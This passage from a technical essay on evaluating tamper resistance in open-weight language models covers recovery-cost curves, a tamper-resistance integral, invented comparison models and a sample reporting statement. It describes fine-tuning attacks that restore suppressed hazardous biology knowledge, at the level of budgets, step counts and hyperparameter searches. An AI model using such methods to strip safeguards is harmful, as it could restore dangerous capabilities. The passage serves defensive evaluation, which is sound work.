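$$H^{*}(C) = \max\{\,H(a) : c(a)\le C,\ U(a)\ge(1-\delta)\,U_0\,\}, \qquad R = \min\{\,C : H^{*}(C)\ge\tau\,\}.$$

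The recovery cost $R$ is the point where the curve first reaches the harm threshold $\tau$. Sakamoto and colleagues likewise distinguish the cost of reaching a fixed target from the result at a fixed budget. Readers can find both on the curve and use their own threshold if they disagree with the developer's.

Zloczower and colleagues plotted curves of this kind for six defences on four models. They trained each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for 3,375 steps, at three learning rates, and evaluated it at 21 points during training. In all 72 runs the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on StrongREJECT. One defence, VAA, held up well on the Zephyr model, whose score never exceeded 0.069. But the defended model began with a general accuracy of 42.5%, compared with 66.4% for the undefended one, so the defence may have worked partly by making the model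 less capable.

Their curves follow individual runs, which can understate what an attacker could achieve. First, the score can fall late in a run as the model deteriorates, whereas an attacker would stop earlier and keep the best version, which is why the formula takes a maximum. Second, the learning rate rose from zero over the first 337 steps, so the model at step 100 was still in the warm-up of a long attack. An attack planned for 100 steps might have done more damage, so a fair test needs a separate search at each budget on the curve.

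A curve also shows whether the testers stopped too soon. Zloczower and colleagues cite a 2019 guide to testing defences against adversarial examples, in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recommended checking that doubling the number of attack steps doesn't make the attack more successful. Carlini and colleagues could think of few realistic attackers who could run 100 steps but not 1,000. If the curve is still rising where the test ends, the testers have found how well the defence holds up to that number of steps, but not where the curve levels off.

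Two hypothetical models show why the whole curve matters. Model A's developers suppressed its biology knowledge and made the model hard to fine-tune, while model B was trained on filtered data. Both start at 25% on WMDP-Bio. The table gives the best accuracy an attacker can reach with each budget.

| Attacker's budget | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|
| $10 | 26% | 34% |
| $100 | 28% | 42% |
| $1,000 | 66% | 50% |
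| $10,000 | 68% | 58% |

When the attacker spends up to $100, A is clearly more resistant. Somewhere between $100 and $1,000, the attacker finds settings that defeat A's defence and recovers nearly all the hidden knowledge at once. B becomes less safe from the start, but slowly, because the attacker has to teach it the subject. At $1,000 or more, B is safer.

The threshold also changes the ranking. If it is 40%, $100 is enough to break B but not A. If it is 60%, A breaks for $1,000 or less, and B withstands even the $10,000 attack. A developer worried about casual misusers would have good reason to prefer A, and one worried about a well-funded group should choose B.

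### TamperTest and what a single number conceals

People who compare many models will still want one number for each. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, propose the tamper resistance integral:

$$\text{TRI} = \int_0^T S(t)\,K(t)\,dt.$$

Here $t$ is the number of fine-tuning steps so far and $T$ is the length of the attack. $S(t)$ is the model's safety, measured by its error rate on WMDP-Bio, and $K(t)$ is its capability, measured by its average accuracy on three general tests. Because the two are multiplied, a model scores well only if it is safe and capable at the same time. The integral adds up the results over the whole attack, so a model that resists the attack for 400 steps scores higher than one that fails after 50, even if they end in the same state. The published scores are all below 0.4, so the integral was evidently divided by $T$ to give an average.

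Dahlgren and Muhamed ran four 500-step attacks on 11 models and measured each model every 100 steps. Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini came first with a score of 0.358, although it has no special defence against tampering. TAR came last with 0.145, with a very high average safety of 0.917 but an average capability of only 0.144.

TAR's safety score is suspiciously good. Its error rate of 91.7% means it answered about 8% of the questions correctly, when guessing would get 25% right. The model must often have failed to produce a usable answer, so much of its measured safety was probably damage. The integral correctly gives TAR a low total, but a reader who saw only 0.145 couldn't tell whether the model was damaged or unsafe. Safety of 0.75 with capability of 0.4 also gives the same total, 0.30, as safety of 0.5 with capability of 0.6, even though the first model does no better than guessing on the biology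 questions and the second answers half of them correctly.

The score also depends on the model's starting point, so a model that never knew much biology can score well without resisting fine-tuning. Small differences in score are weak evidence that a defence works. One defended version of Llama 3 scored 0.321, compared with 0.316 for undefended Llama 3.1, which was not the model the defence had modified. Changing the batch size from 8 to 4 moved the baseline's score by 0.022, more than four times the difference between those two scores.

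All the attacks used the same learning rate and stopped at 500 steps, so the integral can't show what happens with a learning-rate search or a longer run. An average over budgets has the same weakness. The invented models A and B average 47% and 46% across the four accuracies, so a league table would show them nearly tied even though they suit very different purposes.

### A reporting statement

A short statement can include most of what a reader needs to judge a claim. This example is for a hypothetical model with eight billion weights.

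| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | WMDP-Bio accuracy stays below 35% after full or low-rank fine-tuning on up to 50 million tokens of specialist biology text |
| Outside the claim | Longer training, attacks without training, text that a user supplies in the prompt |
| Testers | Three outside engineers with full knowledge of the defence; 160 hours of work, with AI coding agents |
| Search | 200 runs with a standard trainer, then 20 seeds for each of the best three attacks |
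| Cost | About 440 H100-hours ($1,750); specialist data worth an estimated $20,000 |
| Worst result | 33% on new questions, with general ability down 4% |
| Undefended control | 70% before and 71% after the same attacks |
| Never-taught control | 32% after the same attacks |
| Low-effort removal | No success in 20 attempts, so the success rate could be up to 14% |
| Harmless customisation | 2 of 100 jobs passed 35%, both of them in virology |
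| Side effects | General ability down 1 point; no change on ordinary biology questions; harmless fine-tuning takes 5% longer |
| Version and date | Version 1.2, November 2026; test again after any change to the weights, or within a year |

The full recovery curves should accompany the statement. From the table alone, a company could see that fine-tuning the model for customer service is probably safe, and a virology department could see that it needs to test its own version. A regulator would notice that the worst result is only two points below the limit, and might ask for a test with a longer attack.

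### Unsolved practical problems

The protocol takes so much computing that most university groups can't afford it, though a large developer can. At the rates used for the H100 estimates above, a sweep of 40 full-length trials would cost about $1,600 for a model with 70 billion weights and about $9,000 for one with 405 billion. Running eight kinds of attack on the defended model and its undefended control takes 16 sweeps, which would cost about $25,000 for the smaller model and $146,000 for the larger. These totals leave out scoring, repeated seeds and separate searches for each point on the curve.

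Testers could save money by starting with many short trials and continuing only the best, but this is risky because some defences work by delaying the attack. The settings that eventually succeed may look poor at first, and the tester would discard them. Testers could also search on a smaller model from the same family and transfer the best settings, but nobody has shown that the strongest attack on a small defended model is also the strongest on a large one. Casper and colleagues note that researchers don't yet know which attacks are essential and which duplicate others. Finding out would probably save more money than any shortcut in the search.

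No one can run the full protocol on the thousands of modified models in circulation. A hosting platform could test the most popular original models thoroughly and check their descendants briefly, though the brief checks will miss some failures.

A realistic test of a biology safeguard is dangerous because it needs texts that would help an attacker, and a successful attack produces the model that the safeguard was supposed to prevent. Zloczower and colleagues used only existing public data, reported overall scores instead of harmful answers, and released none of the attacked models. These are sensible precautions for tests of refusals. For weapons-related knowledge, testers could publish a full test on a harmless stand-in, such as the medical knowledge that Rathi and Radford filtered out, and have a vetted body run the real test in private. Outsiders could then check the method but not the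 private result, which matters most.

It's also unclear how long a result remains valid. Any change to the weights calls for a new test, even one intended as a repair, like the correction that left TAR worse at ordinary biology. A new kind of attack or a large fall in the price of computing is also a reason to test again. If the model fails the later test, other developers can avoid the same defence, and companies that build on the model can stop relying on it.
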